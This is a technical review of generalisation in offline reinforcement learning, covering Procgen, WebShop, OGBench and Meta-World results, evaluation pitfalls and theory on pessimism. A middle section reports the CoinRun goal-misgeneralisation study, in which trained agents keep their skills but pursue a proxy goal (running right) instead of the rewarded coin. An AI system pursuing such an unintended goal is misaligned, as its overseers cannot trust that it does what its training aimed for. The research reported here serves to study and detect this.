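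The transformers learned the training levels nearly as well as plain behavioral cloning did, but their scores dropped more on new levels. In Miner, the transformer trained by behavioral cloning scored 11.10 on the training levels and 1.53 on new ones.

All six offline methods scored below PPO on average, but PPO had a data advantage. It trained on 25 million steps in which it chose its own actions, while each offline method trained on one million steps collected by another agent.

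Ranking by generalisation gap would reorder some of these methods. In Heist, cloning lost 5.36 points between training and test levels, while conservative Q-learning lost 3.30 because it had never learned the training levels well. On the mixed data, all six methods had similar average gaps, so cloning's higher test scores there came mainly from learning the training levels better.

### Training and testing on one level

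To rule out faulty implementations of the offline methods, Mediratta and colleagues repeated the experiment, training and testing on the same single level, once with seed 40 and once with seed 1.

With mixed data, cloning's advantage disappeared. On level 40, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games. On level 1, it matched or beat cloning and the transformers in nine of the 16 games, beating them in Bigfish, Fruitbot, Heist and Jumper. With expert data, most methods came close to PPO on level 40.

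The methods therefore worked in the kind of test they were designed for, but performed worse when the data came from many levels. So a ranking from a single-environment benchmark such as D4RL can be wrong for a user whose environments vary.

### New shopping instructions

The reward function stays the same across Procgen levels, but in WebShop it changes with each instruction. WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. The agent reads an instruction, such as a request for a blue electric foot grinder under 50 dollars, and has to choose a product, select its options and buy it. A new instruction also changes the starting page, but the site works the same way.

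The WebShop data came from 452 human shopping sessions, 398 for training and 54 for validation, and the test used 500 other instructions. A separate pretrained model wrote the search queries, so the agents only had to choose from the available actions. The comparison included only behavioral cloning, BCQ and conservative Q-learning, because the other methods did not suit WebShop's long texts or changing list of actions.

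Cloning earned the highest average score on the test instructions and made the most perfect purchases. The gap between its training and test scores was small, but this depended on when training stopped, because with longer training all three methods improved on the training instructions and got worse on the new ones. The test also did not hold out whole product categories, so a new instruction could still ask for a familiar kind of item.

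### More levels against more data

In the Procgen experiments, adding training levels improved scores on new levels more than recording more play on the same levels. Mediratta and colleagues kept the dataset at a million steps and raised the number of training levels in stages from 200 to 100,000. Scores on the training levels hardly changed, while scores on new levels rose for every method. When they kept the number of levels at 200 and used ten times as much data, both scores rose only slightly and the gap between them stayed about the same.

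The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the number of levels, because the recordings for each set of levels came from a new PPO agent trained on that set. An agent trained on 100,000 levels may behave in ways that are more useful to copy, however many levels the dataset contains.

More varied data did not always help. When the data came from the whole training history of a PPO agent, including its early mistakes, every method did badly even on the 200 training levels, and behavioural cloning's normalised score was below 0. In WebShop, where larger datasets also contained more instructions, scores rose as the dataset grew to about 500 sessions and then changed little, even with 10,000.

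### Why cloning might generalise better

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that pessimism is the cause, though they did not test this. On a new level nearly everything is unfamiliar, so a method that avoids actions missing from the dataset may fall back on poor behaviour. A cloned policy has no such restriction and can copy what the expert did on the most similar training screen.

In *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that merging recordings from several environments without labels produces data that looks like it came from one average environment. An offline method then learns the best policy for that average environment, which may not exist.

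Their example has two environments, one state and three actions:

| Action | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Reward in the merged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| down | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The recorded expert nearly always goes up in environment 1, occasionally choosing middle, and always goes down in environment 2. The data therefore contain no examples of up or down failing. An offline learner treats both as safe and earns 0 on average across the two environments, while always choosing middle would earn 0.5.

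The example explains how offline learning can fail, but a cloned policy would do hardly any better, because it would choose up and down about equally often and also earn about 0. Wang and colleagues point out that cloning at least converges to the expert's behaviour, which helps when the screen contains enough information about the level for the expert's choice to be right.

They also show that pessimistic methods can generalise if they keep the data from different environments apart. Their guarantee caps the shortfall at the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of environments. The second depends on how well the recordings cover good behaviour in each environment. Extra recordings from the same environments can reduce only the second term, which fits the finding that adding levels helped more than adding data.

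### The structure of pessimism

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the amount of pessimism need not matter at all, as long as it respects the symmetries of the task, meaning the changes to a situation that leave the best action the same.

An invented example shows the idea. Suppose left and right are equally good in every version of a task, with a true value of 1, and a third action, wait, is worth 0.5. A learner that subtracts 10 from every value gets −9, −9 and −9.5. It is absurdly pessimistic, but it still avoids waiting. Now suppose the recordings show only left in one version and only right in another, and the learner subtracts 6 from whichever is missing:

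| | left | right | wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| version A | 1 | −5 | 0.5 |
| version B | −5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| halfway between, if the network blends the two | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |

The learner acts correctly in both training versions. In the unseen version between them, it waits, although it is less pessimistic than the learner that subtracted 10.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove two results for infinitely wide neural networks trained to reproduce a given set of values. First, if the pessimistic values are symmetric and leave a large enough margin between good and bad actions, the policy is optimal in new contexts with high probability, however large the pessimism. Second, in some tasks, mild but asymmetric pessimism is certain to give a worse policy than extreme symmetric pessimism.

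The experiment tested ordinary finite networks on a simulated arm with two joints. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. The network trained with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and was tested at positions all around the circle. The task looks the same after a rotation, so the ideal policy ignores the angle. The table gives test returns averaged over 50 runs, with a maximum of about 1.

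| Largest underestimate | Symmetric values | Asymmetric values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

More pessimism helped in the symmetric case, probably because it widened the margin between good and bad actions. In the last row, the network with asymmetric values failed even at the training positions, scoring 0.51, so the two middle rows are better evidence about generalisation.

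In real offline learning, the form that pessimism takes depends on the data, which are seldom symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained IQL on recordings from a single shoulder position and tested two ways of teaching it the symmetry. With suboptimal data, IQL scored 0.32 with neither method, 0.61 when they added rotated copies of the observations, and 0.85 with a consistency loss, which penalizes different outputs for an observation and its rotated copy. With expert data, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 0.94 and 0.98.

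These results weaken the claim that strong pessimism must harm generalisation. They do not explain the Procgen scores, because the experiments used only the rotating arm. The remedy also requires someone to know the symmetry in advance, and platform games and online shops, unlike the arm, have no obvious symmetry.

### Comparing the gap with random play

All of these arguments take the test scores at face value. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) argues that a test return or a gap means little until the tester has measured the return from random play on the same levels, which Keshari calls the random floor.

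Keshari trained PPO agents online rather than on an offline dataset. The agents trained on 200 levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual 25 million. There were six runs per game, and the agent from each run played 384 episodes on unseen levels. A policy that picked uniformly at random from the 15 actions then played the same levels.

Keshari also scored every trained policy both by sampling each action from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action, which is the greedy rule. The table gives returns on unseen levels for five of the games.

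| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

The same Miner networks scored five times the floor under one rule for choosing actions and about half the floor under the other. The effect was reversed in Fruitbot, where agents did better with greedy actions, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other. The rule made little difference in Starpilot, where the policies favored particular actions more strongly.

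Greedy play can do worse than random play if it repeats a failing move forever, since a random player would eventually try something else. Keshari considers this plausible but did not isolate the effect. Another possible explanation is that several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, for example, three actions all move left, so a policy that favors moving left may split its probability among them, leaving a different action as the single most likely one. But adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not raise the scores; Miner fell to 0.47 and Heist to 0.08.

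Each Heist level gives a reward of either 10 or 0, so the average return shows what share of levels was finished. The sampled policies finished about 29% of unseen levels, and random play finished about 32%. Keshari also trained Heist agents for 25 million steps, with more parallel copies of the game. Their return on training levels rose to 6.94, well above the random-play floor of 3.54, but their return on unseen levels was 3.00, still indistinguishable from random play. These results give no sign that the agents kept any of their skill on new levels, which the gap of 3.94 between the two returns would not show on its own.

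A small gap between scores on training and unseen levels can also be misleading, because a policy can play badly on both. In the 8-million-step Heist runs, the gap was 1.54 with sampled actions and 0.71 with greedy ones, but the greedy policies played worse than chance on both sets of levels.

The offline Heist scores also look poor beside this floor. After training on expert data, all six of Mediratta and colleagues' methods averaged between 0.44 and 2.42 on unseen Heist levels, below Keshari's floor of 3.15. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different evaluation code, but cloning probably led in Heist only among policies that had all failed to transfer. In Miner, cloning scored 7.85, far above the floor of 1.17, while the other five methods scored between 1.46 and 2.21.

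Procgen scores are usually normalised so that zero is the return of a policy trained without seeing the screen. For Heist, that return is 3.5 and the maximum is 10, so cloning's return of 2.42 becomes (2.42 − 3.5) / (10 − 3.5) = −0.17, which is below the policy that cannot see the screen. The headline figure can hide a failure like this one because it is an interquartile mean over all games.

Keshari then examined the evaluation code of twelve published Procgen projects. Eleven test on unseen levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents like these. Nine inherit sampling from a default or from the training loop rather than setting it explicitly at evaluation. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. Sampling was the better rule for the undecided policies in Miner, Heist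 and CoinRun, but readers can't tell which policy a score measures unless they know which rule was used.

The small training budget limits these findings. After 8 million training steps, the agents had an average normalised test score of only 0.19. Better-trained policies may favour one action more strongly and so be less sensitive to the action rule. Beating the floor also shows little, since CoinRun and Dodgeball agents did so while scoring close to 0 on the normalised scale. The study did not measure how the choice of rule affects policies trained offline.

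### Moving the coin

An agent can score far above random play on unseen levels and still have learned the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent starts at the left of the level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.

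Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO until the agents reached the coin reliably, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specified. They distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

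They made the distinction exact by comparing two explanations of a recorded path, one in which the policy was pursuing some goal and one in which it was fixed and had no goal. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

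Ordinary test levels could not have revealed the problem in CoinRun because they come from the same program as the training levels, which always puts the coin at the right-hand end. On every such level, an agent that has learned to seek the coin takes the same path and scores the same 10 points as one that has learned to go right. Their generalisation gaps are therefore identical, however many levels are tested. Keshari's CoinRun agents had a gap of only 0.02, which fits either goal equally well.

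More training levels of the same kind do not help the agent either. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent often touched the coin while moving right, but it did not turn back when it missed.

Agents pursued the coin much more reliably when Langosco and colleagues broke its link with the wall by placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The "diversity" that improved scores in the offline experiments was a larger number of levels, whereas the CoinRun agents needed variety in where the coin was, so that reaching it was no longer the same as reaching the wall.

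Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, which PPO trains alongside the policy to estimate future reward. On 950 images from CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to assign high value to the end wall, but the policy had learned to move right and did not simply follow the critic. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent carried on through it in all 114 trials.

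Other games gave similar results. Agents trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained on levels with more chests than keys sought out more keys than they could use when tested on levels with more keys than chests, although only opening chests earned a reward. Each test exposed the substitute goal because the experimenters had guessed what it might be and changed the environment accordingly.

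### Training on the test questions

A small gap may also mean that the test split asks for little beyond the training split. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked this for language models, using a deliberately unfair comparison. They trained one model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", directly on its test questions. Both then answered the test questions. The Oracle Performance Gap is

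OPG = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary model's accuracy) / (oracle's accuracy)

The oracle should have a clear advantage if the test questions require something that a model can't learn from the training questions, but it had almost none. Training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. The table gives percentage accuracies for the larger of the two main models, which has 7 billion parameters.

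| Benchmark | Before this training | Trained on the training split | Trained on the test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 |
| HeadQA (healthcare questions) | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these splits are too similar to measure further progress in generalisation. Another possibility is that reinforcement learning is worse than supervised training at memorising the test questions. Supervised training on worked solutions from the MATH training split gave 42.00%, against 64.20% after supervised training on the test split, an OPG of about 35%. Training on the test questions can therefore raise the score, and a near-zero OPG depends on the training method as well as the split.

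Their other tests support the view that the benchmark scores overstate generality. When they rewrote MATH problems to include an invented rule, such as a different order of arithmetic operations, accuracy fell from 74.80% to 41.20%. In another test, a model they trained on 2,000 similar problems gained 7.25 percentage points on the problems most like the training set and lost 2.5 points on those least like it. The loss is weak evidence because each group had only 80 problems, so 2.5 points is a difference of two problems.

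OPG can also be applied to Procgen, where it is simpler to estimate because the same program generates the training and test levels. An agent's return on its own training levels therefore roughly approximates what an oracle trained on the test levels would earn. For cloning with expert data, OPG is about 69% in Heist, (7.78 − 2.42) / 7.78, and 13% in CoinRun. By this measure, Heist is a demanding test of generalisation and CoinRun is a much easier one, in part because its coin is always in the same place.

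## OGBench: reaching new goals from old data

OGBench, short for Offline Goal-Conditioned RL Benchmark, changes the goal within a fixed world, whereas Procgen changes the level and keeps the objective. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is designed to test whether one policy, trained on recordings without rewards, can reach any state a tester specifies.

### One policy, many goals

A goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g) receives the current state s and a goal g, which is simply another state. Each goal defines its own reward function:

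R_g = 1 on reaching g, and 0 otherwise

One dataset therefore supports as many tasks as there are states to reach, without a hand-written reward for any of them. With discounting, the ideal policy gets from any state to any other in the fewest steps. Some objectives, such as running at a steady speed forever, don't fit the form of reaching a state.

The recordings rarely show a robot heading for the goal that a tester will choose. Hindsight relabelling gets round this by picking goals after the fact. Take a small maze with a junction, B. Cell A is to its left, C to its right, D above it and E below it, and there is a dead end, F, above A. The dataset has three trips:

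- A → B → C
- D → B → E
- A → F

The test is to get from A to E, which no trip does. With γ = 0.9, the learner can work it out like this:

1. Take the recorded step from B down to E and label it with the goal E. The step reaches the goal, so moving down from B is worth 1.
2. Take the step from A to B and give it the same goal. It earns no reward itself, but the best move from B is worth 1, so moving right from A is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
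3. Take the step from A to F, again with the goal E. No recording leads on from F, so moving up stays at 0.

The policy now goes right at A and down at B. The learner can use the same three trips to repeat this for every other goal.

Goal-conditioned cloning also relabels, but only with states that come later in the same trip. It learns to go right from A if the goal is B or C, and up if the goal is F. Its training data never pairs A with E, so its action for that pair depends on how the network generalises.

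### Eight environments and 85 datasets

| Environment | What the agent does | Steps in the longest test task |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | moves a point through a maze | about 600 |
| AntMaze | walks a four-legged robot through a maze | about 1,000 |
| HumanoidMaze | walks a humanoid with 21 controllable joints through a maze | about 3,000 |
| AntSoccer | dribbles a ball with the four-legged robot | about 1,000 |
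| Cube | arranges one to four blocks with a robot arm | about 400 |
| Scene | handles a block, a drawer, a window and two locks | about 400 |
| Puzzle | presses buttons that also switch their neighbours' colours | about 800 |
| Powderworld | draws a picture with materials such as sand, water and fire | about 100 |

Scripts and trained controllers produced all the data, so Park and colleagues could vary one property at a time. In the mazes, the "navigate" recordings show long trips between random points. The "stitch" recordings cover the same maze in trips of at most four cells, and a test route may require joining up to eight of these trips. The "explore" recordings show a robot changing direction at random every ten steps. To test long horizons, they added a "giant" maze twice the size of the large one.

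In the "teleport" maze, a robot that enters a black hole comes out of one of three white holes at random, and one of the three is in a dead end. A learner that bases its estimates only on lucky jumps will overestimate the value of entering a black hole.

Each dataset comes with five test tasks, each with a start and a goal, and the score is the average percentage of attempts that succeed across the five. This average can hide large differences between tasks. On one dataset for the 20-button puzzle, two methods scored 19 with no measurable spread between runs. Each had probably learned to reach one of the five goals almost every time and never the other four.

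### Results at release

Park and colleagues ran six methods. One was cloning, and two were versions of implicit Q-learning adapted to goals: GCIVL, which learns only the values of states, and GCIQL, which also learns the values of actions. QRL learns a distance between states that obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third state is never shorter. CRL learns to distinguish states that followed an action in the recordings from states picked at random, so it learns the values of the recorded behaviour, not the best behaviour. HIQL trains two policies, one that chooses a nearby subgoal and one that moves towards it.

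The table gives success rates in per cent, for agents that receive exact positions instead of images.

| Dataset | Cloning | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| AntMaze large, stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| AntMaze large, explore | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AntMaze teleport, navigate | 26 | 39 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
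| HumanoidMaze giant, navigate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| AntSoccer arena, navigate | 5 | 47 | 50 | 8 | 23 | 58 |
| Cube, one block | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Cube, three blocks | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Scene | 5 | 42 | 51 | 5 | 19 | 38 |
| Puzzle, 9 buttons | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

No method was best on every kind of task. HIQL led in most of the walking tasks, GCIQL in most of the arm tasks, QRL in most of the PointMaze tasks, and GCIVL in drawing. CRL scored far above GCIQL on AntMaze but far below it on Puzzle, so how the two rank depends on which tasks are tested.

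The stitch data hurt CRL much more than HIQL in the large maze, as expected, since CRL only evaluates recorded behaviour. But the comparison doesn't test stitching alone. In the medium maze, cloning did better on the stitch data than on the long trips (45 against 29), perhaps because a robot on a short trip takes a more direct route to wherever it ends up.

The teleport results are also mixed. Park and colleagues attribute the drop in HIQL's and QRL's scores to the methods' bias towards lucky outcomes, but GCIVL has the same bias and scored higher in the teleport maze than in the large one.

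Scores on several tasks stayed near zero. No method given exact positions moved four blocks into place, and the best result with three was 9%, on a noisier dataset than the one in the table. On the giant mazes' stitch data, no walking robot got above 3%, and the humanoid working from images never got above 1% in any maze. Park and colleagues kept these tasks to leave room for later methods to improve. They believe the data are sufficient, but they estimated this from the amounts that easier versions needed, so a score of zero could still be partly due to the dataset.

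### The single-task variants

OGBench can also serve as an ordinary offline benchmark. A researcher fixes one of the five goals and relabels the whole dataset with a reward equal to minus the number of unfinished subtasks. In a maze, the reward is −1 per step until the robot arrives, and in the 24-button puzzle it ranges from −24 to 0. Relabeling the 82 walking and arm datasets for each of their five goals gives 410 tasks, and methods built for D4RL can run on them unchanged.

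The recorded behaviour still was not aimed at the test task, so a method has to pick out and combine the useful parts. However, the single-task version no longer requires one policy to handle goals named at test time. A score of 60 there describes five policies, each trained for a goal known in advance and useless for any other, whereas the same goal-conditioned score describes a single policy. In the arm tasks, the single-task reward also reveals partial progress, which the goal-conditioned agent has to infer.

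Much recent work uses these variants. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports on 50 of them, and *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) uses variants from ten domains. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) uses only the default task in each environment for its analysis, which is one goal out of five. Park and colleagues had suggested this to save computing time, but testing a single goal is the weakness they criticised in D4RL's AntMaze. In the large maze, GCIQL beat QRL by 64 to 37 on one dataset with D4RL's single goal, but QRL won by 75 to 34 with OGBench's five goals. The recorded data also differed, so the number of goals may not explain the whole reversal.

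Papers that keep the goal-conditioned form usually test on part of the suite. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) reports results on 20 tasks, and *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 22 of the 85 datasets. An "OGBench average" therefore means little unless the reader knows which tasks it includes.

### Scores in 2026

Most of the recent gains come from better handling of long tasks. A one-step Bellman update moves value back by a single step, so an estimate for a goal 1,000 steps away may rest on a chain of 1,000 other estimates, each with its own error. Looking n steps ahead shortens the chain:

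target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ,aₙ)

However, the n steps are recorded from the behaviour policy. If that policy acted badly, the target is lower than the return a better policy could achieve. A learned model of the world could simulate the new policy's steps instead, but when a model predicts one step at a time, its errors accumulate because each prediction is the input to the next.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) train a model that takes a number n and directly predicts the state the current policy will reach n steps later. The learner draws n at random and builds its target from the reward and value at the predicted state. Predictions are hardest for the rare, very large values of n, so the method caps n. By the end of training, the average n before the cap is about five steps on standard tasks and ten on long ones.

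The tests used 100 single-task variants, and the table gives average success rates in per cent. The closest competing method, a geometric horizon model, also predicts states several steps ahead in one jump, but the number of steps can't be specified.

| Tasks | ReBRAC, one-step updates | Several recorded steps | Geometric horizon model | Universal horizon model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 standard | 35 | 52 | 48 | 55 |
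| 25 with noisy data | 23 | 23 | 38 | 39 |
| 25 long-horizon | 5 | 13 | 16 | 22 |

Chung and colleagues report a 14% improvement over the strongest competing method. This is a relative improvement, from an average of about 37.5% to 43% over all 100 tasks.

The new method reached 56% with three blocks and 16% with four, while the methods tested at OGBench's release, which also used exact positions and the same kind of recordings, reached at most 4% and 0%. These results are not directly comparable, because Chung and colleagues trained a separate policy for each goal, used the graded reward, and had ten million recorded steps, while the released three-block dataset has three million. The new method also did worse than others on some tasks. In the giant humanoid maze it reached 10%, while simply using several recorded steps reached 46%. On Scene it scored 43%, against 97% for MAC, a model-based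 method that plans in chunks of actions and fails completely in the giant AntMaze.

For the original goal-conditioned problem, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, report an average of 64 on five of the hardest long tasks, where the best earlier method had 55. They cut each recorded segment in half repeatedly until single steps remain, then learn the values of the short pieces before the long ones:

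V(s,g) = V(s,w) × V(w,g), where w is the midpoint

Here V is γ raised to the number of steps, so multiplying values adds distances. A segment of 1,024 steps needs only ten rounds of joining. This gives the length of the recorded route, which may be longer than necessary, so Jeon and Lee add a second training objective that links different trips to find shorter routes. Performance fell when they removed either part.

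### Learning values and using them

A method can fail for reasons other than poor value estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) considered two such reasons in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, which predates OGBench and uses other tasks. The policy may make poor use of good values, or it may go wrong in states that the recordings do not contain.

To separate the first cause from bad values, they varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy independently, in 15,488 training runs. They also derived policies from the same values in different ways, including weighted cloning, as in AWAC, and TD3+BC's rule of seeking high-valued actions near the recorded ones. On recordings of a simulated walker exploring, weighted cloning scored 99 and TD3+BC's rule scored 191, with values learned by the same algorithm. TD3+BC's rule did at least as well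 in 15 of 16 settings. Weighted cloning can only blend actions in the data, whereas TD3+BC's rule can move somewhat beyond them.

To study unfamiliar states, the researchers let offline-trained agents practise on six D4RL tasks and tracked how far the policy's actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, this error fell only on states the agent itself visited and stayed flat on recorded states. The error on visited states was also the best predictor of success. The agents had apparently learned what they could about the recorded states and were failing on other states.

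One remedy is to record more varied behaviour, even if it is worse. In OGBench, when Park and colleagues removed the noise from an expert's block-moving demonstrations, the success rate fell from 99% to 6%. Another remedy, without collecting new data, is to slightly adjust each of the agent's actions at test time in the direction that raises its learned value. This improved results on many tasks.

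The study found an exception in a large AntMaze with a single goal, where learning the values mattered more than how the policy used them. The 2026 results also suggest that learning the values can matter more. Chung and colleagues derived the policy the same way for their version of ReBRAC and their own method, so the rise from 5% to 22% on long tasks came from better values. How much each factor matters seems to depend heavily on the length of the task.

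### Is a new pairing a form of generalisation?

Fu and colleagues treated stitching in D4RL as different from generalisation, since the agent only visits places in the data. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) argue that it is a form of generalisation, which they call combinatorial. In the small maze, A and E both appear in the recordings but never in the same trip. If the robots that start at A only ever go on to C or F, a million more trips will not contain the pair either. Ordinary generalisation, from a sample to more data of the same kind, therefore does not guarantee that a cloned policy can get from A to E.

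They measure it with a gap:

gap = (success on pairs reachable by joining trips) − (success on pairs found within single trips)

Ghugare and colleagues found the supposedly unseen pairs in D4RL's maze data, which weakens the case that D4RL maze scores prove stitching. On new datasets without the pairs, two methods based on supervised learning failed even with abundant data. Ghugare and colleagues then improved cloning by swapping goals between trips that pass close to each other. If one trip goes from A to B and another goes through B to E, "go right from A to reach B" can become "go right from A to reach E". This improved success by up to 2.5 times, but it requires a reliable way to judge which states are close.

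*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) changes how the network encodes states and leaves the goals unchanged. During cloning, the network is also trained to predict its encoding of a state a random number of steps later, so states along the same routes end up with similar encodings. If the encodings of E and B are similar, a robot at A that is given the goal E will set off towards B, and the training data covers the rest of the route from there.

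This raised cloning's average success rate across eight OGBench datasets from 26% to 35%, while the best of the four offline reinforcement learning methods in the comparison averaged 25%. But the main comparison left out methods that choose subgoals. One of these, HIQL, had scored 67% on the large AntMaze stitch dataset when OGBench was released, compared with 19% for the improved cloning. When Lawson and colleagues moved the goal further away along each route, success dropped once the distance exceeded four cells, the length of a training trip. In the giant maze, none of their methods ever reached the distant goals.

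Agents can therefore reach new goals from old data, but they succeed less often as the goals get farther away. OGBench tests this ability only in the environment where the agent was trained. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the dynamics never change between training and testing, and that no test involves entirely new objects. The robot's body and the maze's walls stay the same. In the mazes, the goal is also a place that appears in the training data, and only its pairing with the starting point can be new.

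The 24-button version of Puzzle has 16,777,216 arrangements. The five million recorded steps can't cover them all, so a test may well require an arrangement that the agent has never seen. The best score at release was 18%, again on a noisier dataset. The nine-button version has only 512 arrangements, random pressing probably produced most of them, and GCIQL scored 95%.

OGBench results can therefore support claims about reaching new goals in a familiar environment, but not about handling new environments. An agent that can reach every corner of the giant maze has learned the distances between places in that maze. If someone moved a wall, many of those distances would be wrong, and the agent would have no recordings of the new layout to correct them with.

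## Meta-World: fifty robot tasks and two reward functions

Unlike OGBench, which changes the goal in a familiar environment, Meta-World changes the task. One policy controls the same robot arm in up to 50 tasks, such as opening a door, pressing a button and inserting a peg. Researchers compare multi-task methods by this policy's average success rate. Many of these comparisons were unsound because the benchmark's reward functions had changed without documentation, and papers compared results from the old and new versions.

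### The arm and its tasks

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) designed the tasks in *Meta-World* to be more alike than Atari games but more varied than the tasks in earlier tests of meta-reinforcement learning. Atari games differ so much in appearance, controls and objectives that learning one seldom helps with another. In the earlier meta-reinforcement learning tests, a "new task" often meant running in a new direction. Meta-World's 50 tasks all use a simulated Sawyer robot arm at a table. The arm closes drawers, turns taps, puts plates in a cabinet, pushes a mug under a coffee machine and drops a basketball through a hoop.

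An action is four numbers, three to move the hand and one for the gripper. In the current version, the agent observes 39 numbers. Eighteen describe the hand, the gripper and up to two objects, another 18 describe the same things at the previous step, and three give the position of the goal. The agent therefore gets exact coordinates and does not have to find anything in a camera image.

The positions of objects and goals can vary within each task. If they were fixed, an agent could memorise that anything in one spot is a door and anything in another is a drawer. Variation also makes tasks overlap, because closing a drawer and pushing a block can look almost the same from some starting positions.

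Each task has a reward function that gives partial credit at every step, for example for reaching, gripping and moving an object. The benchmark score doesn't use this reward. It is the mean success rate over all tasks, where an attempt succeeds if the object gets close enough to its goal, typically within a few centimetres. A success rate doesn't show which reward the agent trained on, which probably helped the change of rewards go unnoticed.

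### Which sets test new tasks

| Set | Training tasks | Test tasks | Does the agent get a task label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10 | 10 | the same 10 | yes |
| MT50 | 50 | the same 50 | yes |
| ML10 | 10 | 5 others | no |
| ML45 | 45 | 5 others | no |

MT stands for multi-task and ML for meta-learning. On MT10, the one-hot label, a single 1 among zeros, adds ten numbers to the observation, bringing the total to 49 (*To Retain or to Adapt*, 2026).

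An agent in the ML (meta-learning) benchmarks has to work out from experience what its task is. McLean and colleagues give it ten practice episodes on each held-out task and then test it three times at each goal position. Only ML10 and ML45 provide evidence about new tasks. MT50 has no test tasks, according to the Farama Foundation's official documentation, *Benchmark Descriptions*.

Some papers nevertheless describe the MT score as a measure of generalisation. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes average success on MT50 to reflect the robot's ability to handle "varied and unseen goal configurations". The score would then measure generalisation to new positions rather than new tasks, and only if the test positions were new. The standard software, however, tests multi-task agents in their training environments.

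### Methods for sharing a network

When one network learns several tasks, an update that improves one can make another worse. Gradient projection tries to prevent this by editing the updates. PCGrad, the best-known example, computes a gradient for each task, which is the direction in which the weights should change. If two gradients g₁ and g₂ point in conflicting directions, so that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

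new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 and the new g₁ is (0.5, 0.5). This is at right angles to g₂, so a small step along it neither helps nor harms the second task.

Other methods change the network, and the simplest gives soft actor-critic a separate output layer, or head, for each task while sharing the earlier layers. In the first Meta-World tests, where positions were fixed, this multi-head version succeeded in 88% of attempts on MT10 and 35.85% on MT50. The single-head version succeeded in 39.5% of attempts on MT10.

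*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization* (2020) divides the network into modules and trains a second network to decide how strongly to combine them. PaCo, short for parameter-compositional, learns K complete sets of weights φ₁ to φ_K and mixes them differently for each task:

weights for task τ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

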